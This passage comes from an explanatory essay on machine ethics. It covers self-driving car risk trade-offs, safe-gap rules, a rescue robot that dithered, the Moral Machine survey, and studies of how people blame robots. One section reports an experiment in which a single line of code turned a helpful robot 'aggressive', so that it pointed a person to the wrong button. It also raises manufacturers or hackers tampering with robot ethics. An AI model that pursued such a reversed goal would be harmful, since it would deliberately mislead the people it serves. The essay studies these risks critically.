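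The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the true chance of hitting someone is three in a thousand rather than one in a thousand, the expected harm of swerving is 0.3 and braking is better. Rare events are hard to estimate, which is some reason to prefer the more cautious policy. But strictly avoiding the worst case is a poor rule, because it would make the car brake even if the chance of hitting someone were one in a billion. Braking would also have had a terrible worst case if the designers had remembered that the vehicle behind might be a lorry.

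Neither calculation covers the other two meanings of "good". The car may have to cross a solid white line to swerve, which would break a traffic rule. Its maker may have programmed it to minimise expected harm out of concern for the public or because the company's lawyers expected smaller claims, and the car would behave the same way in both cases.

### Why a selfish robot would destroy trust

Kuipers argues that a robot shouldn't simply choose whatever brings it the highest expected utility. He accepts that a utility function can in principle include other people's welfare. In practice, he says, it usually represents only the agent's own reward, and he uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what then goes wrong. The police hold two partners in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. Their sentences depend on what both of them do:

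| | Your partner stays silent | Your partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year each | You get 4 years, your partner goes free |
| You testify | You go free, your partner gets 4 years | 3 years each |

If your partner stays silent, you do better by testifying, because you go free instead of spending a year in prison. If your partner testifies, you still do better by testifying, because you get three years instead of four. Your partner can reason the same way, so two people who each look after their own interests will both testify and spend three years in prison. They could have got one year each, but only if each had trusted the other to stay silent.

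Robots that maximized only their own reward would create the same problem on a larger scale. A delivery robot that pushes in front of people at every doorway will save a little time on each trip. Once all delivery robots do it, people will stop making room for them, and both will be slower than before.

Kuipers treats morality as a means of building trust, whereas people often describe trust as a response to moral behaviour. He argues that societies prosper through cooperation, which requires trust, and that moral rules and other social norms are ways of encouraging people to be trustworthy. His simplest example is driving on the right. When people could drive anywhere on the road, they all had to go slowly and still got into jams and accidents. A shared norm made driving faster and safer without anyone negotiating with each oncoming driver. On this view, a robot decides well when it follows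 the norms that allow people to depend on one another.

The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument against selfish robots, but not against maximising as such. If both prisoners wanted to minimise the total years served, each would stay silent whatever the other did. Staying silent instead of testifying reduces the total from four years to two if the other prisoner is silent, and from six to four if the other testifies.

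Kuipers has other objections to a robot that maximises everyone's welfare. The calculation is often too slow. In medicine, for example, analysts may need to search the literature and interview the patient at length first. Maximising total welfare can also justify repellent acts, or require someone to neglect her family because strangers need help more. The care robot might likewise do more good by leaving the old man alone one night because a neighbour was in greater need, but his daughter could then no longer count on it.

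A harder problem for Kuipers's account is that norms can be bad. Suppose the staff of a nursing home habitually discuss patients in front of them as if they weren't there. A robot that learned to do the same would fit in, and the staff might trust it, but it would treat the patients badly. Kuipers notes that norms vary between societies and leaves the matter outside his article. He explains why a robot should follow norms that make cooperation possible, but we need another standard to decide which norms are worth following.

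### Rules, cases and hindsight

A robot has to apply norms quickly, in situations that nobody foresaw. Kuipers proposes a design that combines three traditions in ethics. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their effects on everyone's welfare, and virtue ethics by what a person of good character would do. People learn this last kind of judgment largely from examples and practice.

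The robot would store its moral knowledge as cases. Each case records a situation, the action taken, the situation that followed and a verdict, such as "good" or "bad". In one example, two people fight and one kills the other, which is bad. In another, two people argue and reach an agreement, which is good. A robot that meets two people in conflict would retrieve both cases and try to bring about an outcome more like the second.

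A case with most of its details removed is in effect a rule. The first example becomes a prohibition on killing. A rule applies to more situations than a detailed case does but is worse at distinguishing situations that call for different verdicts, so the robot would use both rules and cases. In an emergency, it would match the situation to its stored cases and act at once. Afterwards, it would examine the consequences and add the experience to its memory. Over a much longer period, it would turn groups of similar cases into new rules.

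To learn properly from past cases, a robot has to judge each decision by whether it was reasonable given the information it had beforehand, rather than by its outcome. Suppose it wakes the old man for his medicine and he falls on his way to the bathroom. If it records the case as bad because he fell, it may stop waking him even though waking him was the better choice. A lucky outcome could likewise teach it to take a foolish risk. Kuipers suggests using slow utilitarian analysis to check whether a quick decision was justified, but his design is a sketch. He lists as open questions whether a robot can compute such verdicts at all and how it could learn the concepts that some of them need, such as "self-defence".

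### The Deadly Dilemma

People often ask what a self-driving car should do if it must either hit a pedestrian, perhaps a child who has run into the road, or crash and harm its passengers. Kuipers calls this the Deadly Dilemma. Both answers threaten trust, because the public has reason to keep a car off the roads if it would sacrifice a pedestrian, and few people will want to buy one that would sacrifice its passengers.

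He replies that the dilemma distracts engineers from more useful work. It is extremely rare, while near misses, in which a good driver can find a third option, are much more common. A car can learn from these to avoid the dilemma. For example, a good driver slows down when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be running after it. Driver error is associated with 94 per cent of crashes, so a self-driving car would have many chances to show that it is safer. If many cars share the same moral knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about the others.

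This is sensible advice about what to work on first, but it doesn't settle what the car should do if the child is already in front of it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that people need to agree on this in advance, however rare such cases are. They also point out that cars distribute risk even when nobody is certain to be hurt. Slowing down for the ball protects a child who may not be there and slightly endangers the passengers if another car is close behind. A car makes small trade-offs like this on every trip, even when it avoids the dilemma, so they probably matter more than the dilemma does.

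### How much distance is enough?

One way to deal with everyday risk is to give the car precise rules and judge it by whether it follows them. The driving-technology company Mobileye developed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents them as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

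"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues against judging a car by its results alone. Human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in every million hours, and the paper predicts that the public will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. To show this statistically, a company would have to test its cars for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. A good record over a shorter distance may be luck, since a car that causes an average of one death per million hours has about a 37 per cent chance of causing none in its first million.

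They also reject the demand that a self-driving car should never be in an accident. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from hitting it. They require only that a self-driving car never *cause* an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It must not hit a car from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must treat right of way as "given, not taken". It must take care where it can't see far. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

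To turn the ban on hitting a car from behind into a number, they imagine the worst that can reasonably happen. The front car brakes hard. The rear car doesn't react at first and even speeds up, then brakes until it stops. The safe gap is the one that just prevents a collision:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the fastest it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car is assumed to brake at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

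Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake. The safe gap then depends on how hard we assume it will brake:

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 10.25 | 10.25 |
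| Rear car, while braking | 55.13 | 36.75 |
| Front car, until it stops | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Safe gap | 40.38 | 22.00 |

Whether a car following at 30 metres is driving well or badly therefore depends on whether the assumed braking is above or below about 4.9 m/s², even though nothing on the road is different.

Some of these assumptions are matters of fact that engineers can test. If the rear car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, it is false to assume 6. But testing cannot determine how hard a front car must brake before the driver behind can be excused for not stopping in time. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s², it would stop in 20 metres, and a rear car that had kept exactly the 22-metre gap required by the rule could still be 5 metres short of the space it needed and crash.

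Assuming that the front car can brake harder would prevent this, but would require a longer gap. At the extreme, the rear car would have to treat the front car as if it could stop instantly, and the gap in the example would grow to between 47 and 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and argue that regulators should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively, and observes that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

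The advantage of such a rule is that engineers can prove things about it. Two cars can't collide front to rear unless the gap between them first becomes too small. If the rear car responds correctly at that moment, the formula ensures that it will stop in time, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap gets too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this result using theorem-proving software. But the proof covers only cars that behave as the model assumes. It can't show that a regulator has chosen the right values, or what the car should do about the fallen branch, where avoiding one accident carries a small risk of causing another.

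### The robot that couldn't choose

Rules for safe driving mostly specify what a car must not do. Some roboticists have tried to build robots that also act to protect people. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation that predicted what would happen to the robot and to others nearby for each of about thirty possible actions. It simulated the next ten seconds and ran again every half second.

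They illustrate the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous to the person, and puts its own safety first only if every action is equally safe for her. Here it turns right and bumps into her, which is slightly dangerous for both of them but keeps her out of the hole.

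In the experiments, a second robot played the person and the hole was a marked area of the arena floor. The ethical robot intercepted the other robot every time. The researchers then added a third robot to play a second person, and both headed for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it always had time to save one.

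Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, explains that the robot sometimes dithered. It started towards one robot, noticed the other, turned towards that one, and lost so much time that it reached neither. None of these decisions was unreasonable, since each sent it towards a robot in danger, so the failure appears only when we judge the whole sequence. The robot also lacked commitment to a plan, which Bratman considers essential to intention. Its controller kept no record of what it had been doing, so nothing made it continue a rescue it had begun. In the runs where it saved both, it succeeded because small differences in timing happened to leave it enough time, not because it had chosen any better.

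Winfield deliberately didn't program a rule for choosing which of the two robots to rescue, partly because he thought ethicists should decide on one. But the rescuer could have stuck with whichever robot it noticed first, much like tossing a coin, without a theory about whose life was worth more. That is also a moral position, because it treats both as having an equal claim to rescue, but it is easier to defend than a procedure that let both fall 14 times out of 33.

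*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports a model of the consequence engine and a formal check that it chooses actions that keep people from harm when it can. The check verifies that the engine follows the priorities programmed into it, but as the paper acknowledges, someone else must already have decided what those priorities should be.

### Changing one line of code

The choice of priorities matters a great deal because the same predictions can serve very different priorities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine a woman betting on which cup hides a ball. Her robot assistant can see through the cups and points to the right one. They built a version with two small humanoid robots, one standing in for the woman. The woman's stand-in had to walk to one of two buttons, and only the assistant knew which was correct.

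About once a second, the assistant predicted where she was heading and considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It scored the predicted result of each action and chose the best action. When she walked towards the wrong button, it pointed to the correct one. Otherwise, it did nothing.

The researchers then changed a single line of code. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016, preprint) gives three versions of the score. The helpful robot counted only how well the woman did. A competitive robot counted only its own success, and went to the correct button whatever she wanted. An aggressive robot used the negative of the helpful robot's score. It pointed her to the wrong button when she was about to get it right, and did nothing when she was making a mistake.

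The aggressive robot was just as good at predicting her behaviour and choosing accordingly. When a machine has a bad goal, a skilful decision is worse for its victim than a clumsy one, so calling a decision good "given what the machine knew" is incomplete unless we also state the machine's goal.

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that their result is hardly surprising, since both kinds of behaviour need the same ability to predict what people will do. But they conclude that the danger of tampering raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. A manufacturer could secretly adjust the ethics to make money, an owner could choose bad settings, or hackers could take over a whole fleet. They were more hopeful in the preprint, where they still advocated ethical robots but wanted laws to prevent their misuse.

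The paper's later conclusion, that a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon, goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment didn't include such a robot. Any car that predicts where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them has a penalty for hitting them somewhere in its planner, and a hacker could reverse that too. The care robot's planner scores a late dose at −10. If someone changed this to +10, the robot would choose actions that made the old man miss his medicine. An explicit line of ethical code is an obvious target for a hacker, but an inspector can also find it easily.

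### Whose standard?

One way to choose a self-driving car's priorities is to ask the public. Awad and colleagues created the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors accidents in which a self-driving car was bound to kill someone. In one, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors chose the outcome they preferred in thirteen accidents per session. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices.

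The scenarios varied nine things, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were human, and whether they were crossing legally. For each, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than another. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the young roughly three times in four, a 49-percentage-point advantage over the old.

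The preference for sparing children conflicts with official advice. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars should put human life before that of animals, as most visitors to Awad and colleagues' survey website preferred. The commission left open whether cars might sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that officials who refuse to let cars favour children should be ready to explain themselves when a car kills a child to spare an adult, though they don't claim that governments must allow it.

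Public preferences also vary, more between countries than between demographic groups. Among the nearly half a million visitors who gave details about themselves, preferences varied in strength with age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, but never in direction. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, including one that was mostly Western and another that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The clusters differed substantially on some preferences, so a car that followed local opinion might have to apply different ethical rules in different countries.

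The website may also be a poor measure of what people want from real cars. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the scenarios assumed the car knew exactly who was in front of it and who would die. The car at the fallen branch knows neither, and a preference between deaths that are certain doesn't tell it how to compare a 2 per cent chance of one injury with a 0.1 per cent chance of another. Visitors also had to choose a victim. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) points out that many people take a neutral option in similar dilemmas when they can, so forced choices may exaggerate how strongly they feel. For example, someone who chose to spare the athlete may not want cars to consider fitness at all.

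A more basic objection is that even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that it is a fallacy to derive what a car ought to do from facts about people's preferences, which may rest on prejudice. *Machine Ethics* illustrates the point with schools, where parents would be indignant if a government told teachers that being ethical means imitating the majority.

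*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. Researchers later proposed combining people's answers to make decisions for cars where no agreed moral principles exist. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes this method, in which a computer infers each participant's preferences, averages them, and has the car choose the option that scores highest on the average.

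That paper finds that averaging people's preferences can be unfair when groups disagree. Suppose seven people in ten prefer that a car protect its passengers and three prefer, just as strongly, that it protect pedestrians. The average favours the passengers, so the car protects them every time. The minority never gets its way, although a lottery could have given it three accidents in ten. People may still prefer a fixed rule because it makes cars predictable, but averaging doesn't by itself make the rule a fair compromise.

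More recent work uses the same dilemmas to examine other machines. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models given different personas on the nine comparisons. Such studies can show whether a model's answers resemble people's, but not whether those answers are right, unless the survey's answers were right.

A different approach is to judge the public's answers by moral theories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* takes the 51,122 people who answered all thirteen dilemmas and counts how often each of them followed or broke the principles of several theories. The paper leaves out sex, fitness and social status because the theories don't treat people differently on those grounds, although visitors to the website did, weakly. This suggests that governments can use the survey to predict which rules will be unpopular,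 but that deciding which preferences a car should ignore takes moral argument.

### Can a machine do wrong?

Vanderelst and Winfield hold that robots are tools and that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour. If so, perhaps a robot's decisions can have bad results but can never be wrong, just as a roof tile does nothing wrong when it falls and kills someone.

Machines can be wrong in the sense that a chess program can make the wrong move or a calculator can give the wrong answer. A robot differs from the tile because it compares several actions and selects one, so we can assess its choice as well as the result. We can also check whether it followed a rule. A gap of 30 metres is too short under the stricter assumption whether a person or a computer is driving. Judging a robot's motives is harder, because that depends on whether it can act for reasons of its own.

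Blameworthy wrongdoing seems to require more than this. Kuipers thinks it is unclear whether robots will ever be able to take responsibility, in the sense of caring about what they stand to lose by failing. For now, if a society bans a robot for breaking its norms, only the designer, manufacturer or owner minds. Kuipers still thinks we can hold robots to those norms, because a robot doesn't have to be a full moral agent to follow them.

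A comment quoted in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* suggests that Winfield's robot can consider consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, but cannot choose the right action all things considered. Suppose it sees a workman climbing into a hole to mend a pipe, predicts that he will fall, and knocks him away from the edge. Its rule required this, but the decision was bad because the workman had a good reason to be there and the robot could not take that into account. If anyone deserves blame, it is probably whoever deployed the robot near roadworks.

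Whether a machine is a moral agent could also affect how people design it. Many people believe that a person must not kill one man to save five others. Even if this prohibition applies only to moral agents, the people who program a self-driving car are agents, and they can't escape it by getting a machine to do the killing. The car's own lack of agency therefore doesn't justify programming it to do whatever saves the most lives.

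The programmers of a self-driving car have a better defence than a bystander who picks out a particular man to die. They write the rule years earlier, without knowing whom it will save or kill, and it may reduce the risk to almost everybody. But if the rule usually saves the people in a full car by hitting a single pedestrian, people who walk everywhere will bear more of the risk. They could reasonably object to the programmers' decision even if they accepted that the car itself can't wrong them.

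Sometimes nobody may be to blame for a robot's bad decision. Suppose the care robot smells smoke at night, concludes that the house is on fire and drags the old man out of bed, breaking his arm. The smoke came from a neighbour's barbecue. The engineers had tested the robot thoroughly, and the family had used it as instructed. A nurse who did this without looking out of the window would owe him an apology, but it is unclear who, if anyone, owes him one when a robot does it. His daughter can still say that the robot decided badly without finding a culprit, and the engineers can still make it check for a fire before it moves him.

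## Do people judge a machine's decision as they would a person's?

Many people are willing to blame a robot, though some philosophers think this is absurd. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, review earlier experiments by Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. The rest presumably felt that the question made little sense. An average blame rating for a robot may therefore combine answers from people who disagree about whether it can deserve blame.

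Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies. Researchers write a short story about a person making a decision, replace the person with a robot for some participants, and compare how the two groups judge the decision.

### One death or four

In 2015 Malle and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They used a version of the trolley problem in which a person or a robot can either let four people die or divert the danger so that it kills one. Participants thought it less wrong for the robot than for the person to sacrifice the one, and they blamed the robot more than the person for letting the four die. They seem to have expected the robot to choose the option with fewer deaths.

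*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) then varied the robot's appearance. As Stuart and Kneer describe it, some participants read about a human and others about a humanoid robot, a plainly mechanical robot on wheels, or an AI housed in a box. Participants blamed the humanoid about as much as the human, but blamed the less humanlike machines more for failing to save the four. This time they judged the same action equally wrong whoever performed it. Malle and colleagues concluded that people who read only the word "robot" tend to picture a mechanical one, so the results of such experiments can depend on how participants imagine a robot that the story doesn't describe.

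*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) examined how people judge a decision about a missile strike. Participants saw artificial agents less readily than humans as part of a social structure, and justified their actions differently. People may find excuses for a human pilot in his relations with superiors and comrades that they wouldn't think of for a drone. Perhaps they also excuse a person who can't bring himself to kill someone, but see no reason for a machine to hesitate.

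Scheutz and Malle point out that in the 2015 story, the one death was a side effect of saving the four. They wrote another story in which a human or robot repairman deliberately uses one person as a means to save the others. People who accept a robot that knowingly causes a death as a side effect might not accept one that needs the death to carry out its plan, so the original results don't cover every kind of sacrifice.

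A robot may attract more blame even when it only gives advice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) gives these average blame ratings for advisers who recommended either acting or doing nothing:

| Advice | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Do nothing | 3.39 | 5.26 |

There was very strong evidence that people blamed the robot more overall. The gap looks wider for advice to do nothing, which would fit the trolley results, but the statistical tests could not establish that it really was wider.

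### Who should decide?

People can blame a robot no more than they would blame a person and still not want it to make the decision. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, surveyed about 240 people in the United States and Canada on who should make the life-and-death decisions in a new model of car. Half read that a human driver would make them, and half that "an autonomous computer program" would. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the human driver's acceptability 4.33 and the program's 2.80. The difference is very large (1.6 standard deviations), but 2.80 is only just below the middle of the scale, so many participants may not have been firmly against the program. "Averse" here means that they found it less acceptable than a human.

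The story didn't describe how well the person or the program would drive, so participants may have assumed that the program would have more accidents. Bigman and Gray addressed this in later studies of medical and military decisions by telling participants how the decision turned out. People still preferred a human to have made it, even when the result was good.

Bigman and Gray propose that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they believe such decisions require a complete mind and machines can neither fully think nor feel. Their statistical analysis supported this, but one of their experiments makes the part about feeling less convincing. Describing a machine as more capable of feeling did not make participants more willing to let it decide. Describing it as more expert did, but only when the description made its advantage especially obvious. Participants were also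 less averse when the machine only gave advice and a human made the final decision.

The preference for humans may not extend to every kind of decision. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* mentions research by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If so, people might approve more of a care robot that let an old man refuse his pill against the doctor's instructions than of a nurse who did the same.

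### Poisoned groundwater

Stuart and Kneer's own experiment used a story in which a farming company puts Jarvis in charge of its potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, but the fertiliser also pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis knows about the pollution in some versions but not in others. In a dry season many local people become seriously ill, while in a rainy one the water dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

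Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis knew what would happen mattered far more than anything else. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4 per cent for whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. For wrongness, the figures were 19 per cent and practically zero. Participants mostly disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, even when Jarvis had known what would happen, and their answers were about the same for the man, the company and the robot.

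Up to this point, participants judged the robot much as they judged the man. But when people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also tended to blame the robot less when people became ill than when the rain had prevented any harm. People usually blame one another more when the result is worse, and Stuart and Kneer found this for the employee and the company in the versions where Jarvis had not known about the pollution.

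They call the robot's case the "inverse outcome effect". They explain that people who learn of a serious harm want to hold a human responsible, whereas blaming a robot for a near miss does not excuse any person. They worry about how this could affect robots that learn from criticism. The old man's daughter might scold the care robot when it almost gives him the wrong pill, but ring the manufacturer when it does give him the wrong pill, so the robot would receive more criticism for the near miss than for the accident.

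The evidence that harm reduces blame for a robot is weak. The difference in blame between the dry and rainy seasons was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told a very similar story to 347 people and found that the outcome had no significant effect on how much they blamed the robot. It is safer to conclude that the outcome had little effect on blame for Jarvis the robot than that harm reduced it.

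### Did participants think the robot really knew?

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot "knew" about the pollution. They showed participants the story again with four statements: that Jarvis knew the fertiliser would pollute the water, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people meant the word loosely, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the weaker phrase "had information" for the robot. They didn't, and their preferences were much the same for the robot, the man and the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to robots, and that this may be why people blame them.

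This conclusion is too strong, because participants rated each statement separately and did not have to choose between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could agree with both statements whatever they meant by "knew". The story also included the words "Jarvis knows this", so their answers may show only that they had read it carefully.

People would give the same answers if they treated robots as depictions of characters. A theatregoer who says that Hamlet knew his uncle was a murderer won't put "knew" in quotation marks, because within the play Hamlet does know. Participants who read about Jarvis were also reading a story, and they could have answered the same way without believing that any existing robot knows anything.

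Kneer and Stuart's other experiment offers somewhat better evidence, because it described three versions of the robot. The simplest had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated version also had those concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions; for example, it had learned about distress by associating it with a low battery.

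In all three stories, Jarvis was aware of a 20 per cent risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants were still much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was endangering people's health, and they blamed it less. They thought the action was about equally wrong in all three cases, and adding emotions did not significantly change their judgements of knowledge or blame.

So participants did more than repeat the word "aware" from the story. They apparently considered what the robot would need in order to know that people were at risk. But a robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, and a reader could work that out as easily about a fictional robot as about a real one.

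### Harmful and helpful side effects

Jarvis used the fertiliser to grow more potatoes, and the pollution was a side effect. Experiments about human agents have found that people judge side effects in a peculiar way. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a new programme to make money. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment, but doesn't care. Other people read the same story, except that the programme will help the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

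According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments rebuilt for AI agents that simulate human participants, 82 per cent of Knobe's participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally, with 39 people in each group. In a second story with 42 participants, about a lieutenant whose order affected his soldiers' safety, the figures were 77 and 30 per cent.

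This "side-effect effect" is hard to reconcile with the view that intention depends only on the agent's state of mind, because the chairman has the same goal and the same indifference in both stories. By Ward and colleagues' formal test, he intended neither effect, since he would have started the programme even if the environmental harm or benefit had been certain to happen without it.

One explanation is that moral disapproval influences what people call intentional. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Uttich and Lombrozo, who suggest instead that the judgment depends on whether the agent breaks a norm, moral or otherwise. Acting despite a norm reveals much more about a person than happening to do good while pursuing profit, because it shows how little the norm matters to him.

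If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the effect should also appear with a robot that people think is subject to the norm. Stuart and Kneer's experiment can't show whether it does, because the side effect was harmful in every version. The questionnaire in their preprint included a question about whether Jarvis polluted the water "intentionally", but their analysis covers only knowledge and desire.

A proper test would compare a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater with one that cleans it, with the man and the robot equally indifferent to both effects. If participants said that the man polluted the water intentionally but did not clean it intentionally, and that the robot did neither intentionally, they would probably be treating the robot as a machine with a goal and no attitude to norms. If they judged the man and the robot alike, an engineer could not expect to defend a robot by pointing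 out that the harm was never its goal.

### Who else gets the blame?

People are usually responsible for their own decisions, but a robot's decision also involves whoever built it or put it to work. Kneer and Stuart therefore also asked participants about the farming company. When the robot was more sophisticated, participants thought the company less reckless and its use of the robot less wrong. They also tended to blame the company less, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Kneer and Stuart infer that people may transfer blame from a company to a sophisticated robot, which firms could exploit.

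A simpler explanation is that putting a robot in charge of fertiliser really is less reckless if the robot understands what pollution is. A company that left its fields to an experienced manager would seem less at fault than one that left them to a trainee, and nobody would think it had unfairly shifted the blame. To show that blame moves from the company to the robot, researchers would have to make the robot seem more like a person without making it any better at the job.

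Lebrun and colleagues' experiment on car sales made a similar comparison, but of suspicion rather than blame. When the human seller had to negotiate prices with his manager, participants suspected the manager of a hidden agenda about half a point more than when the seller set his own prices. With the robot, it made almost no difference who set the prices. If people saw a robot under orders as merely an extension of its manager, they should have suspected the manager more when the robot had to negotiate prices. However, the evidence for this difference between the human and the robot was only marginal.

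Other research suggests that autonomy does affect how much people blame the robot itself. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a study by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed a human. Yet in a game with a human, computer or robot partner, participants held partners *more* responsible when they thought those partners had less agency. The word "responsible" may explain the conflict, since a player can hold a faulty joystick responsible for losing without blaming it.

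Stedtler and Leventi focus more on how robot errors affect the people nearby. They argue that people already blame one another based on social expectations as well as moral ones. People expect women in particular to help and care for others, and designers often give female voices to machines that do such work. When a robot like this makes a mistake, bystanders may expect a woman to fix it. If the care robot dropped a tray while the old man's daughter and son were both in the room, visitors might think worse of the daughter for leaving it on the floor, but praise the son for picking it up.

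This is a philosophical argument, and Stedtler and Leventi call for experiments to test it. The studies they cite mostly concern reactions to the machine. In one, men preferred female voices for voice assistants that apologized. In another, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. In several other studies, giving a robot a gender did not improve how people perceived it. An experiment with the dropped tray would be easy to run and would directly test the claim about bystanders.

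### Stories and real robots

Even a well-designed vignette gives participants information they would never have about a real robot. Stuart and Kneer's readers learned for certain what Jarvis knew, and Lebrun and colleagues' readers learned that the robot was "capable of thinking on its own". The old man's daughter sees only that the pill is still on its tray at four in the morning. Before she can judge the robot as participants judged Jarvis, she has to find out whether it knew the medicine was due, and she may have no way to do so.

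Vignettes can show how people judge a machine once they accept a particular account of its mind, but not how they arrive at that account. This also limits the finding that people blame robots and humans similarly, because the researchers used the same sentence to describe what the farm manager and the robot knew. In real life, people readily assume that a farm manager knows what fertiliser does, but they might not assume that a machine does.

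Participants also lose nothing by blaming a robot in a story, because they won't need it later. Someone who works with a robot every day may be more forgiving because she has seen it do well, or less forgiving because she has to deal with its mistakes. Stedtler and Leventi mention a study of a team task in which women blamed a robot less and credited it more than men did. This difference may reflect relations within the team as much as the robot's decision.

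### Is it a mistake to judge a machine by its results?

When people can't see what a machine knew or intended, they may have to judge it mainly by the outcome. Some evidence suggests that they do judge machines harshly for bad outcomes. According to Stuart and Kneer's review, a study by Hong found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and that the gap grew with the harm. Stuart and Kneer's own experiments with Jarvis found no such pattern.

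Judging by results can be perfectly rational when there is nothing better to judge by. Suppose that careful care robots miss one dose in 100 and careless ones miss one in 10, and that the daughter has no idea which kind she has. She thinks either is equally likely. After a single missed dose, the probability that her robot is careless rises from 50 to 91 per cent:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

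Now suppose the same is true of nurses, but the daughter has met this nurse, checked her references and thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the nurse is careless. After one missed dose, that probability rises to about 34 per cent. The daughter would conclude that the robot is probably careless and the nurse probably isn't, although both made the same mistake and she applied the same rule to both. She judges the robot more by its result because she knew less about it beforehand.

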